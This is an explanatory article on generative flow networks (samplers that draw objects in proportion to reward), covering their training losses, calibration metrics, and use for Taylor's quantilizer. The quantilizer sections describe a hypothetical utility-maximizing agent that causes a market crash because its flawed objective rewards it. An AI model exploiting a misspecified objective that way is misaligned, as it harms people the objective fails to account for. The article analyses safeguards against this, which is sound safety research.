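# Learned samplers that draw combinatorial objects in proportion to reward, and their use for quantilization

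## Sampling in proportion to reward, and what a quantilizer promises

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network that builds an object one piece at a time, for example a molecule from chemical fragments or a graph from edges. Researchers train it to produce each finished object with probability proportional to the object's reward, a positive score. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning, where maximizing expected reward generally means putting all the probability on the single best sequence of actions. A GFlowNet should keep producing many different good objects, and produce the better ones more often.

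Drug discovery motivated the design. A laboratory can often test a large batch of candidate molecules but can run only a few such rounds, so it wants a varied batch. The score used to pick the batch is also only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the chemists care about, and it can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues give the example of docking simulations, which estimate how well a small molecule binds to a protein. These are a cheap proxy for tests on cells, which are in turn a cheap proxy for clinical trials. If the proxy overrates one family of molecules, a batch drawn entirely from that family fails as a whole.

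AI safety researchers worry about the same weakness in systems that choose plans. A system that searches hard for the highest-scoring plan may find one that scores high only because the score is wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among the better options that a trusted source would produce. A sampler that favours good objects without concentrating on the very best looks like a possible way to build such an agent.

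### The target and its missing constant

The objects in question are combinatorial: they consist of pieces that fit together in an enormous number of ways. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, lists organic molecules, protein sequences, crystals and directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of arrows between points that never form a loop. Write x for a finished object and R(x) for its reward. The target probability of x is

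R(x) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x′), the sum running over every possible object x′.

Dividing each reward by the partition function Z, the sum of all the rewards, gives probabilities that add up to one. Nobody can carry out that sum when the space is large. Deleu counts about 10¹⁸ directed acyclic graphs on 10 nodes and about 10⁷² on 20 nodes. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would finish the first sum in roughly 30 years. The second would take about 10⁶³ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

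We can compare the target probabilities of two objects without knowing Z. The probability of x divided by that of y is R(x)/R(y), because Z cancels, so we know how much more often x should appear than y even if we don't know how often either should appear. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the classical family of sampling methods, relies on this cancellation. Its best-known form, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, repeatedly proposes a small change to the current object and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of rewards. After enough steps, the chain visits objects in proportion to their rewards. Deleu notes that this can take very many steps when regions of high probability lie far apart with little probability between them, since a chain of small changes has to cross the gap.

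A GFlowNet replaces the long chain with a short trajectory, a sequence of steps from an empty start state to a finished object. The network supplies the probability of each step. The computationally intensive search happens once, during training, when the loss function penalizes any mismatch in the flow of probability through the steps, and sampling afterwards takes little computation.

### Temperature

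A proportional sampler can return mostly low-reward objects when there are many of them. If one object has reward 100 and a million others have reward 1, the sampler draws the best object only about once in 10,000 draws, even though it is 100 times as likely as any other single object. *QGFN* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to train the network on R(x) raised to a power β, typically much greater than 1. This power is called the inverse temperature, by analogy with physics. With β = 3, the best object's weight rises to a million, which equals the combined weight of the others, so it takes half of all draws.

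For example, four objects with rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 4 have a total reward of 8, so their target probabilities are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Squaring the rewards gives 1, 1, 4 and 16, which sum to 22.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.999 |

At β = 0, all four objects would be equally likely. As β grows, the sampler approaches a maximizer, and at β = 10 the two are hard to distinguish. A description of a GFlowNet as sampling "in proportion to reward" should therefore specify the power of the reward, because a large β can remove most of the difference from reward maximization.

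### Coverage, collapse and calibration

A mode is a high-reward object, or a region of such objects, separated from other modes by low-reward objects. Some researchers count every object above a chosen reward threshold as a mode, while others count separate wells in an energy landscape, so mode counts from different studies are seldom directly comparable. Mode coverage is the share of modes that a sampler reaches. Mode collapse is a failure in which the sampler concentrates on a few modes.

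Calibration is a stricter demand. A calibrated sampler gives each object a probability that agrees with R(x)/Z, so it has to reach the modes and also visit them in the right proportions. Two measures of disagreement recur in the literature. For a sampler's distribution P and a target T, the total variation distance is

TV(P, T) = ½ Σ |P(x) − T(x)|,

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no object in common. It equals the largest error that P makes about the probability of any set of objects. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

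KL(P‖T) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / T(x)].

It is zero only when the two distributions agree, it has no upper limit, and it changes when P and T swap places.

The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters for detecting collapse. Suppose the target puts probability 0.5 on each of two modes and the sampler puts all but one millionth of its probability on the first. KL(sampler‖target) is then about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and it stays near that value however small the second mode's probability under the sampler becomes. KL(target‖sampler) is about 6.2 and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. They differ because KL(sampler‖target) averages over the sampler's own draws, which almost never include the second mode, while KL(target‖sampler) averages over draws from the target, half of which come from that mode. *SCORENF* (2025) proposes checking for collapse by looking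 for a poor average log-probability on draws from the target combined with a good one on the sampler's own draws. This is difficult in practice because people turn to neural samplers when they lack independent draws from the target.

A sampler can miss half the target and still get excellent scores if those scores use only its own draws. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) shows this for normalizing flows, networks that reshape random noise into samples from a continuous target. On one two-dimensional test, two of five training methods captured only two wells and their coverage fell to about half, but their effective sample size, a standard quality score whose best value is 1, stayed above 0.97. This score checks whether the ratio of target probability to sampler probability is steady across the draws. A sampler that matches the target's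 proportions within the wells it covers passes the check, because it never draws from the others. Training losses can mislead in the same way. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which neural samplers collapsed while their training objectives looked healthy. Part of the trouble has been a lack of common benchmarks. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried to provide them in *Beyond ELBOs*, with a shared set of tasks and new measures of mode collapse.

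A sampler can also find every mode and still be far from the target distribution. For example, four objects A, B, C and D with rewards 4, 4, 1 and 1 give Z = 10 and target probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so A and B are the modes. A sampler with probabilities 0.78, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1 produces B about twenty times in a thousand draws, so it finds both modes. But it draws B one-twentieth as often as it should and A almost twice as often, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.38.

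This sampler would get top scores on common GFlowNet metrics. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of high-reward objects found, the average reward of those objects, and an "accuracy" that divides the average reward of the samples by the average under the target, capped at 1. The sampler finds both high-reward objects, their average reward is 4, and its draws have an average reward of 3.4, the same as under the target, so its accuracy is 1. Da Silva and colleagues warn that these measures do not necessarily show whether a sampler draws from the right distribution, and they use total variation as the standard wherever they can compute it. The miscalibration of B may be harmless for a chemist who wants a few good leads, but it matters much more for uses that rely on the probabilities themselves, such as quantilization.

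### Taylor's quantilizer and its cost bound

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the problem using an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't account for market crashes. If causing a crash is profitable, an agent that maximizes expected utility will cause one. Taylor's remedy starts from a base distribution γ over actions that people have some reason to trust. It could weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, where q is between 0 and 1.

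*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the definition exact. The quantilizer sorts actions from best to worst by utility U and goes down the list, adding up their base probabilities γ(a), until the total reaches q. Each action above the stopping point gets probability γ(a)/q, the action at the stopping point gets whatever probability remains, and all actions below it get zero. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that can only take actions with nonzero base probability.

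The safety property is that the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. This holds by definition for actions above the stopping point. If their combined base probability is m, they take up m/q of the quantilizer's probability, leaving (q − m)/q for the action at the stopping point. That action's base probability is at least q − m, because adding it brought the total to at least q. Its new probability is therefore at most 1/q times its old one.

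The cost bound follows in one line. Let C(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the utility function leaves out and that nobody can measure. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of action a,

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) C(a) = E_γ[C] / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The step from Q(a) to γ(a)/q requires C to be non-negative. If hidden effects could also be large benefits, these could cancel the harms in the base distribution's average and make it look harmless, while a quantilizer could select only the harms.

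Suppose γ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 plans, of which 999 are harmless and the one with the highest utility has a hidden cost of 1,000,000. The expected cost under γ is 1,000. A maximizer always chooses the bad plan, so its cost is 1,000,000. A 0.1-quantilizer draws at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the bad one with probability 0.01, and its expected cost is 10,000. That is ten times the expected cost under γ, so the bound is tight here. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to reaching into a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple.

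The guarantee doesn't require people to list dangerous actions or estimate C for any single action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that the cost function is unknown except for a limit on its average under the reference distribution. Knowing that limit is still a demanding requirement, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. It also describes q as a risky knob, because lowering it seems to improve performance until a failure that may come suddenly.

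*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a more intuitive argument for quantilizers than the theorem does. It includes them among ways to limit how strongly a system optimizes, on the intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more "optimization pressure" than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. The density ratio, which is an action's probability under the agent divided by its probability under the base distribution, makes this pressure measurable. For the four objects with rewards 1, 1, 2 and 4 and a base distribution that treats them equally, sampling in proportion to reward makes the best object twice as likely as under the base distribution. Squaring the rewards first makes it 2.9 times as likely, and always choosing it makes it 4 times as likely.

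### Whether a trained network can supply the distribution

The cost bound doesn't require the sorting step. It holds for any sampler whose density ratio to the base distribution never exceeds 1/q, including one that reweights the base distribution smoothly instead of cutting it off. GFlowNets and related samplers could therefore be used in place of sorting, provided they stay within that ratio.

Learned samplers could make quantilization faster. The direct way to quantilize is to draw from the base distribution and discard everything outside the top fraction q, which takes about 1/q draws for each one kept. That is ten draws at q = 0.1, but a million at one in a million, which is a lot of computation when each draw is a long plan. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* judges quantilization quite expensive for the advantage it brings. For small planning problems with a finite number of states,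 *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that computes the quantilizing policy in polynomial time, but methods that list the states can't handle a space of 10⁷² graphs. A network that had learned the distribution would do the search during training and then sample quickly. However, in a comment thread on a proposal for risk-averse AI systems in Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposal's authors called "How would you actually train a quantilizer?" an open problem.

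Bengio and colleagues proved that a GFlowNet samples exactly from R(x)/Z when its flows balance everywhere. Training doesn't achieve exact balance in practice, but *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small training loss limits the KL divergence in both directions, provided that the training samples cover the places where the flows don't balance. This is useful for calibration on average, but a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the largest density ratio over all objects, which can be very large even when the average error is small.

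Suppose the base distribution produces a certain plan once in a billion draws, and the plan carries a hidden cost of a billion, which adds 1 to the expected cost. An exact 0.01-quantilizer would choose the plan at most once in ten million draws, for an expected cost of at most 100. Suppose also that a trained network imitates the quantilizer almost perfectly but chooses this plan once in 100,000 draws. The total variation distance between the two can be as small as 0.00001, yet the plan's expected hidden cost is now 10,000, a hundred times more than the guarantee allows. In a test of 10,000 draws, there is about a 90% chance that the plan would never appear.

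## How generative flow networks are trained

Whether a trained network gives a rare plan its proper probability depends on which equations training enforces and on which construction sequences. Bengio and colleagues took the first of these equations from the study of flows through networks in 2021. Researchers later found that this training is a form of reinforcement learning with an adjusted reward, which matters to anyone hoping to use a GFlowNet instead of a reward maximizer.

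### The construction graph

A GFlowNet's trajectories are paths through a graph. Each node is a state, meaning a partly built or finished object, and each edge is an action that adds a piece. The empty start state is written s₀. Because actions only add pieces, the graph has no cycles. The parents of a state s are the states with an edge into s, and its children are the states that s has an edge to.

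*Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang, Malkin and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple case, black-and-white images. All pixels start blank, and each action paints one blank pixel black or white. With nine pixels, the network chooses among 18 actions at the first step and 16 at the second, rather than among all 512 images at once. Deleu notes that a designer could instead use a graph that connects the start state directly to every finished object, but choosing that single step would be as hard as the original sampling problem.

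The difficulty that GFlowNets address is that several trajectories usually lead to the same object. A program that writes text strictly from left to right can produce each sentence in only one way, and its graph is then a tree. The nine-pixel painter can produce each image in 9! = 362,880 orders. Bengio and colleagues proved what goes wrong if a sampler treats such a graph as a tree and chooses each action in proportion to the total reward of all the continuations that follow it. It draws x with probability

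n(x) R(x) / Σ n(x′) R(x′),

where n(x) is the number of trajectories that end at x. This bias can be enormous. Suppose a molecule consists of distinct fragments that can go on in any order. Ten fragments allow 3,628,800 orders and five allow 120, so at equal reward the larger molecule would appear about 30,000 times as often.

For example, suppose every molecule is made of two fragments, each red or blue, and two blue fragments can't bond. The only possible molecules are then red-red and red-blue. If both have reward 1, each should appear half the time. Red-red has one trajectory, but red-blue has two, since either fragment can come first. A sampler that follows each trajectory in proportion to the reward at its end follows each of the three with probability 1/3, so it is biased toward red-blue, drawing it 2/3 of the time and red-red 1/3 of the time.

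### Flow conservation and the two policies

Bengio and colleagues removed the bias by treating reward as a quantity of water. An amount Z enters at the start state, runs along the edges, and leaves at the finished objects, with exactly R(x) leaving at x. Write F(s→s′) for the flow along an edge and F(s) for the total flow through a state. At every state s′ between the start and the finished objects, the inflow equals the outflow:

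Σ F(s→s′) over parents s = Σ F(s′→s″) over children s″.

The forward policy P_F chooses each action in proportion to the flow along its edge:

P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′) / F(s).

With these choices, a trajectory passes through any state s with probability F(s)/Z. This is true of the start state, which has flow Z and which every trajectory visits. If it is true of all the parents of s′, then the probability of visiting s′ is

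Σ [F(s)/Z] · [F(s→s′)/F(s)] = Σ F(s→s′) / Z = F(s′)/Z,

so it is true of s′ too, and by repetition of every state in the graph. A finished object has flow R(x), and the sampler therefore draws it with probability R(x)/Z.

In the example, the flows along the two edges into red-blue have to add up to 1. The plain sampler in effect let each of them carry 1. Conservation doesn't determine how the two edges share the flow, and the backward policy P_B supplies the missing choice:

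P_B(s|s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′).

The backward policy gives the probability that a trajectory now at s′ came from the parent s. If it assigns equal probability to red-blue's two parents, red and blue, half a unit of flow reaches red-blue through each. The red state then carries 1.5 units and the blue state 0.5, so the forward policy starts with red 3/4 of the time and, after a red fragment, adds another red one 2/3 of the time.

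| Trajectory | Probability without correction | Backward probability | Flow | Probability with balanced flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, then red | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| red, then blue | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| blue, then red | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The two trajectories to red-blue now sum to 1/2, as they should.

The backward policy can also split the reward unevenly. If it attributes 90% of red-blue to the route through red, the red state carries 1.9 units and the sampler starts with red 95% of the time. It then completes red-red with probability 1/1.9, so the overall probability of red-red is 0.95/1.9, which is again 1/2. Each backward policy has exactly one forward policy that samples correctly. Researchers often fix the backward policy to be uniform over the parents of each state, which Zhang and colleagues proved gives the most random forward policy possible on their pixel graph.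 *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) uses a backward policy that favours routes through substructures that good objects share, then freezes it while the forward policy adapts to it.

### Four training losses

A graph with 10⁷² end points has too many flows to list, so a neural network has to estimate them. Each of the common losses takes two estimates of the same flow, one computed forward through the graph and one backward, and squares the logarithm of their ratio. This logarithm, called the log-imbalance, is zero when the two estimates agree.

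Flow matching, the loss from 2021, applies to states:

L_FM(s) = ( log [ total inflow to s / total outflow from s ] )²,

with R(x) in place of the outflow at a finished object. Bengio and colleagues first considered squaring the plain difference between inflow and outflow. They switched to logarithms because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than flows near the end, and a network struggles to output numbers of such different sizes. Flow matching is also expensive, since computing the inflow to a state means running the network on each of its parents.

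*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) covers the second loss, detailed balance, which applies to edges. The network outputs an estimated flow for each state, a forward policy and a backward policy, and the loss compares the two descriptions of the flow along one edge:

L_DB(s→s′) = ( log [ F(s) P_F(s′|s) / ( F(s′) P_B(s|s′) ) ] )².

Both of these losses are local. They resemble temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that corrects each estimate by comparing it with the estimate one step later. When the network samples an object with an unexpectedly high reward, the first update changes only the flow next to that object, and later updates spread the correction back one step at a time. *GFlowNet Foundations* acknowledges that this takes many updates, especially on long trajectories.

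Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that covers a complete trajectory τ from s₀ to x at once:

L_TB(τ) = ( log [ Ẑ · P_F(τ) / ( R(x) · P_B(τ|x) ) ] )².

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities of the steps, P_B(τ|x) is the product of their backward probabilities, and Ẑ is a single learned estimate of Z. A surprising reward now affects every step of the trajectory in one update. Training on molecules also ran up to five times faster than with flow matching, mainly because the network no longer had to process every parent.

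Subtrajectory balance applies the same comparison to any segment of a trajectory, from a state s_m to a later state s_n:

L_SubTB = ( log [ F(s_m) · P_F(segment) / ( F(s_n) · P_B(segment) ) ] )².

A segment of one edge gives detailed balance, and a complete trajectory gives trajectory balance. In practice, training sums the loss over many segments, with weights that depend on their length. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) also defines forward-looking versions of detailed and subtrajectory balance for problems in which a partly built object has a meaningful score. The network then learns only a correction to that score, so it gets useful feedback before the object is finished.

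The weakness of the local losses still affects recent work. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) trains networks to find routes to a goal state and reports that detailed balance converged very slowly. Every trajectory contains the goal, but most single steps do not, so most terms of the loss provide little information about it. Summing trajectory-balance losses over all the opening segments of each route remedied this.

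An untrained network for the red and blue fragments illustrates trajectory balance. It takes each available action with equal probability, uses the even backward policy, and happens to have the correct estimate Ẑ = 2.

| Trajectory | Ẑ · P_F(τ) | R(x) · P_B(τ\|x) | Log-imbalance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, then red | 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.48 |
| red, then blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, then red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

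This network draws red-red only 1/4 of the time. It follows the trajectory with the negative log-imbalance too rarely and the one with the positive log-imbalance too often. The middle trajectory has zero loss even though the sampler is wrong, so low loss on some trajectories doesn't show that the whole distribution is right.

### Why zero loss on every trajectory gives R(x)/Z

Whitammer and colleagues proved that a network with zero trajectory-balance loss on every complete trajectory samples exactly in proportion to reward. The proof is short. Zero loss means that, for every trajectory τ ending at any object x,

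Ẑ · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ|x).

Fix one object x and add up this equation over all the trajectories that end there. The sampler can produce x only by following one of them, so the left side adds up to Ẑ · P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the sampler draws x. On the right, R(x) is the same in every term and multiplies the sum of the backward probabilities. Starting from x and stepping back to a parent again and again always leads to s₀, because the graph is finite and has no loops. The backward policy therefore spreads a total probability of 1 over these trajectories, and the sum is 1. This leaves

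Ẑ · P(x) = R(x).

Summing both sides over all objects gives Ẑ on the left, because the sampler's probabilities sum to 1, and the sum of all rewards, Z, on the right. Hence Ẑ = Z and P(x) = R(x)/Z.

The proof assumes positive rewards, so that the logarithm exists, and allows any backward policy whose probabilities are valid. It also shows that training recovers the partition function without computing the intractable sum directly. The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every trajectory. The nine-pixel painter already has about 186 million trajectories, and training on larger problems samples only a tiny fraction of them.

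The same algebra can be used to estimate the probability that a trained network draws a particular object x. Adding up P_F(τ) over all the trajectories to x is impractical when there are millions of them, so Zhang and colleagues draw a few trajectories backward from x with the backward policy and average the ratio P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x). For the untrained network above, the two trajectories to red-blue have ratios of 0.5 and 1, which average to 0.75, the exact probability that the network draws red-blue. In a perfectly balanced network, every trajectory to x gives the same ratio, so one would be enough.

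### The equivalence with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

An entropy-regularized reinforcement learner maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus at each state of λ times the entropy of its policy there. The entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. When λ = 1 and each action has a fixed result, the best policy follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's total reward.

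If such a learner receives log R(x) on finishing x and nothing before, it follows each trajectory with probability proportional to R(x), which yields the biased probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the two molecules. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the reward removes this bias, refuting the conclusion researchers had drawn from it that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized learning coincide only on trees. The learner also receives log P_B(s|s′) for each step from s to s′. The total reward of a trajectory becomes log [R(x) P_B(τ|x)], so its probability is proportional to R(x) P_B(τ|x), which sums to R(x) over the routes to x. In the example, the added term lowers the total reward of each route to red-blue by log 2, about 0.69, which exactly offsets the advantage of having two routes.

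Tiapkin and colleagues proved that, for a fixed backward policy and λ = 1, the best policy in this problem is identical to the GFlowNet's forward policy. The quantities correspond too. The learner's value of a state, meaning the total reward and entropy bonus it can expect from there on, equals the logarithm of the flow through that state when the policy is optimal. For any policy, the value at the start state is

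V(s₀) = log Z − KL(sampler's trajectories ‖ target trajectories),

where the target draws an object from R(x)/Z and then a route to it from the backward policy. The untrained network has a value of 0.52, against a maximum of log 2, or 0.69, and the shortfall of 0.17 is its divergence from the target.

This formula links the training method to mode collapse. The sampler is the first argument of the divergence, and in that direction the divergence barely penalizes a missing mode. Tiapkin and colleagues also show that when the training trajectories come from the current policy, the trajectory-balance gradient is, on average, twice the gradient of this divergence. A GFlowNet trained only on its own samples therefore gets little push toward regions it never visits, even though its target includes every mode.

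In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) generalized the result by proving that only the total correction along a trajectory matters, so a designer can spread it over the steps in any way and can add rewards for partly built objects. They also connected the losses to older reinforcement learning algorithms, showing that the trajectory and subtrajectory balance losses equal the path consistency learning loss up to a constant factor and that detailed balance corresponds to soft Q-learning.

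Their experiments bear this out. In one, the algorithms built evolutionary trees for six sets of species, where a good tree needs few mutations. The measure was the correlation between a tree's log-probability under the sampler and its reward on a log scale. A perfect sampler would score 1, though so would one that samples at the wrong temperature. These are the results for three of the sets:

| Species set | Trajectory balance | Path consistency learning | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning |
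|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The scores agree closely within each equivalent pair and differ much more between the pairs. The local methods' advantage on sets 1 and 3 doesn't establish a general ranking. They used the forward-looking version here, and trajectory balance and path consistency learning did best on a smaller problem in the same study, with six variables that each take one of five values. That problem can't test the correction, because the sampler may fill in the variables in any order. Every object therefore has the same number of trajectories, 720, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

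By this equivalence, training the sampler is reinforcement learning with two terms added to the reward. The entropy bonus keeps the policy spread out, and the backward term keeps it from favouring objects with many routes. Any restraint in a GFlowNet compared with a maximizer comes from these terms and from the scale of log R(x) relative to them, so an error in their weights changes the distribution. For example, setting λ to 1/2 without adjusting anything else squares both the rewards and the backward probabilities. The two molecules still have reward 1, but each route to red-blue now counts 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the sampler draws red-red 2/3 of the time. Multiplying the backward term by λ as well corrects this, and the sampler then draws objects in proportion to the squared reward.

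This also changes how to read the first comparisons between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2021 that standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), did badly at this kind of sampling. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those runs gave no reward for intermediate steps and, for PPO, weighted entropy by less than 1. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, describe the PPO run as having no entropy term, which would make its optimum the single object with the highest reward. On either account, the 2021 experiments compared GFlowNets with algorithms optimizing a different objective. When Tiapkin and colleagues supplied the right reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm Munchausen DQN converged faster on a standard grid problem than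 all three balance losses they tested with the same fixed backward policy. Some versions of subtrajectory balance overtook it when their backward policies were learned instead of fixed.

### One pass through the training loop

In each training cycle, the program first runs the current forward policy from the start state to generate a batch of trajectories. Whitammer and colleagues used up to a million trajectories in batches of 16 on a grid problem, which took about two hours on one processor core.

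Sampling only from the current forward policy would keep returning to regions already explored, so the program adds exploration, which it can do by flattening the policy's probabilities or occasionally taking a random action. Whitammer and colleagues took random actions with probability 0.0005 when generating bit strings and 0.01 when generating short proteins. With molecules, they cut off one trajectory in ten at a random length. When good objects are already available as data, Zhang and colleagues also start from one of them and take it apart with the backward policy, which produces a complete trajectory through a region that the forward policy may seldom reach.

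Many programs also keep a replay buffer, a store of earlier trajectories or single steps that they mix into later batches. This saves evaluations of the reward and keeps rare finds in training after the policy has drifted away from them, though choosing what to replay can introduce bias. Tiapkin and colleagues' version of soft Q-learning stores single steps. It compares each step with flows from an older, periodically refreshed copy of the network, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

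The program then computes the loss on the batch and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. Suppose the untrained network's batch contains only "blue, then red", which has a log-imbalance of 0.69. With the backward policy fixed, one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the probability of starting with blue from 0.50 to 0.47 and lowers Ẑ from 2 to 1.74. Together, these changes reduce the log-imbalance to 0.48.

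The estimate Ẑ was correct before this step, which made it too low. An update on "red, then red" would raise it again, because that trajectory has a negative log-imbalance. It takes agreement across many trajectories to determine whether a trajectory's own probability or the estimate of Z is wrong. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to let Ẑ learn faster than the policy, and on the grid problem they gave it a learning rate 100 times as high. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues write that training remains inefficient while the estimate is poor. An alternative called VarGrad estimates log Z from each batch instead of learning it, but it still depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

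### Why training can use data from other policies

Off-policy data come from a different policy than the one being trained, and many reinforcement learning methods need to correct for the difference. For example, a policy gradient estimates how the current policy's average reward would change, and averaging over another policy's trajectories generally biases that estimate. The usual correction multiplies each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, which is the trajectory's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For a long trajectory, this weight is a product of many ratios, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

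Balance losses don't need the weights because each of them states a condition on a single state, edge or trajectory. Whether the equation Ẑ · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ|x) holds for a trajectory doesn't depend on how the trajectory was generated. Suppose training draws "red, then red" 98% of the time and each of the other two trajectories 1% of the time. The average loss is still zero only when all three conditions hold, so the solution is the same as with equal shares. Bengio and colleagues proved this property for flow matching, assuming that the training policy can produce every trajectory the correct sampler can produce and that the network can represent the correct flows.

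The first assumption fails if training never includes the trajectory "blue, then red". A network could start with red 30% of the time, then add a second red fragment with probability 2/3, and have Ẑ = 5. It would satisfy both remaining conditions exactly (5 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 1 and 5 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5), so its training loss would be zero. But it would draw red-red 20% of the time and red-blue 80% of the time, because no training condition covers the omitted trajectory. In a planning system, omitting a trajectory could cause the sampler to pick a plan far too often.

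The second assumption also fails to some degree in every large application. The ideal solution can be defined without importance weights, but when a network can't satisfy all the conditions at once, the distribution of the training data determines which errors training reduces and therefore which solution it reaches.

The sampling distribution usually changes during training too. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) notes that the standard gradient formula treats this distribution as fixed, whereas most implementations draw trajectories from a sampler that depends on the forward policy. Each update then changes both the network and the data for the next update. Off-policy data are still valuable because they are the most direct way to add samples from modes that the current policy misses.

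### Policy-gradient training since 2025

The equivalence made it possible to train GFlowNets with policy gradients, the dominant methods in large-scale reinforcement learning for language models. These methods improve the current policy directly, using estimates of its reward and entropy, and don't need flows that agree across the whole graph. They usually train a value function as well, which predicts the return from each state. Errors in the value function mostly add noise to the gradient without changing the objective, whereas an error in Ẑ or in a state's flow directly changes a balance loss.

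Zykova-Myzina and colleagues adapted PPO, the algorithm that had failed in 2021. PPO collects a batch of trajectories and reuses it for several updates. It weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips the ratio, which removes the incentive for large policy changes. Their version, Ent-PPO, includes the step rewards log P_B and a KL penalty for departing from the policy that collected the batch. The penalty follows from the entropy bonus, and its weight must be exactly 1. When they removed only this penalty, performance worsened as the number of updates per batch grew. The full method converged faster and used less data than the standard balance losses on benchmarks ranging from synthetic problems to molecules.

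The value function is hard to learn when many trajectories join and separate again. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, found that a balance loss can teach it. They take the subtrajectory loss, put the exponential of the value in place of the state flow, and hold the forward policy fixed while the value function learns. They proved that the condition behind this loss holds exactly when the value of each state equals

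log F*(s) − KL(sampler's continuations from s ‖ target continuations from s),

where F* is the correct flow. The value is thus the log-flow minus a measure of how badly the policy behaves from that state on. Training alternates between the two parts, improving the value function on a batch and then using it to improve the policy.

Their loss also lets the backward policy learn at the same time as the forward policy, whereas earlier policy-gradient methods either held it fixed or trained it separately. In one approach from 2024 and 2025, for each batch, training first adjusts the backward policy to assign high probability to the trajectories the sampler has just produced, then trains the forward policy against the updated backward policy. Hu and colleagues count such updates, along with the shifting data, among the things that keep changing during GFlowNet training, because a new backward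 policy also changes which forward policy is correct.

Policy gradients are more restricted than balance losses in the data they can use. Ent-PPO learns from trajectories sampled by a recent version of the policy, and its ratios are importance weights. It minimizes the divergence that barely penalizes a missing mode, so faster convergence on a benchmark doesn't by itself show better coverage. Niu and colleagues extend their method to trajectories from a separate data-collection policy, which partly removes the restriction on data.

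## What the proofs guarantee for an imperfectly trained sampler

An exactly balanced sampler draws objects exactly in proportion to reward, but training on a large problem stops with some loss left over. Da Silva and colleagues observed in 2025 that little was known about how much the leftover imbalance matters. Several groups have since proved bounds. Some bounds require a small loss on every trajectory, while others require it only on a random sample or on average. Most limit the total variation distance or the KL divergence from the target distribution. The strongest limits how far any single object's probability can be from its target value.

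### How one error in the flow spreads

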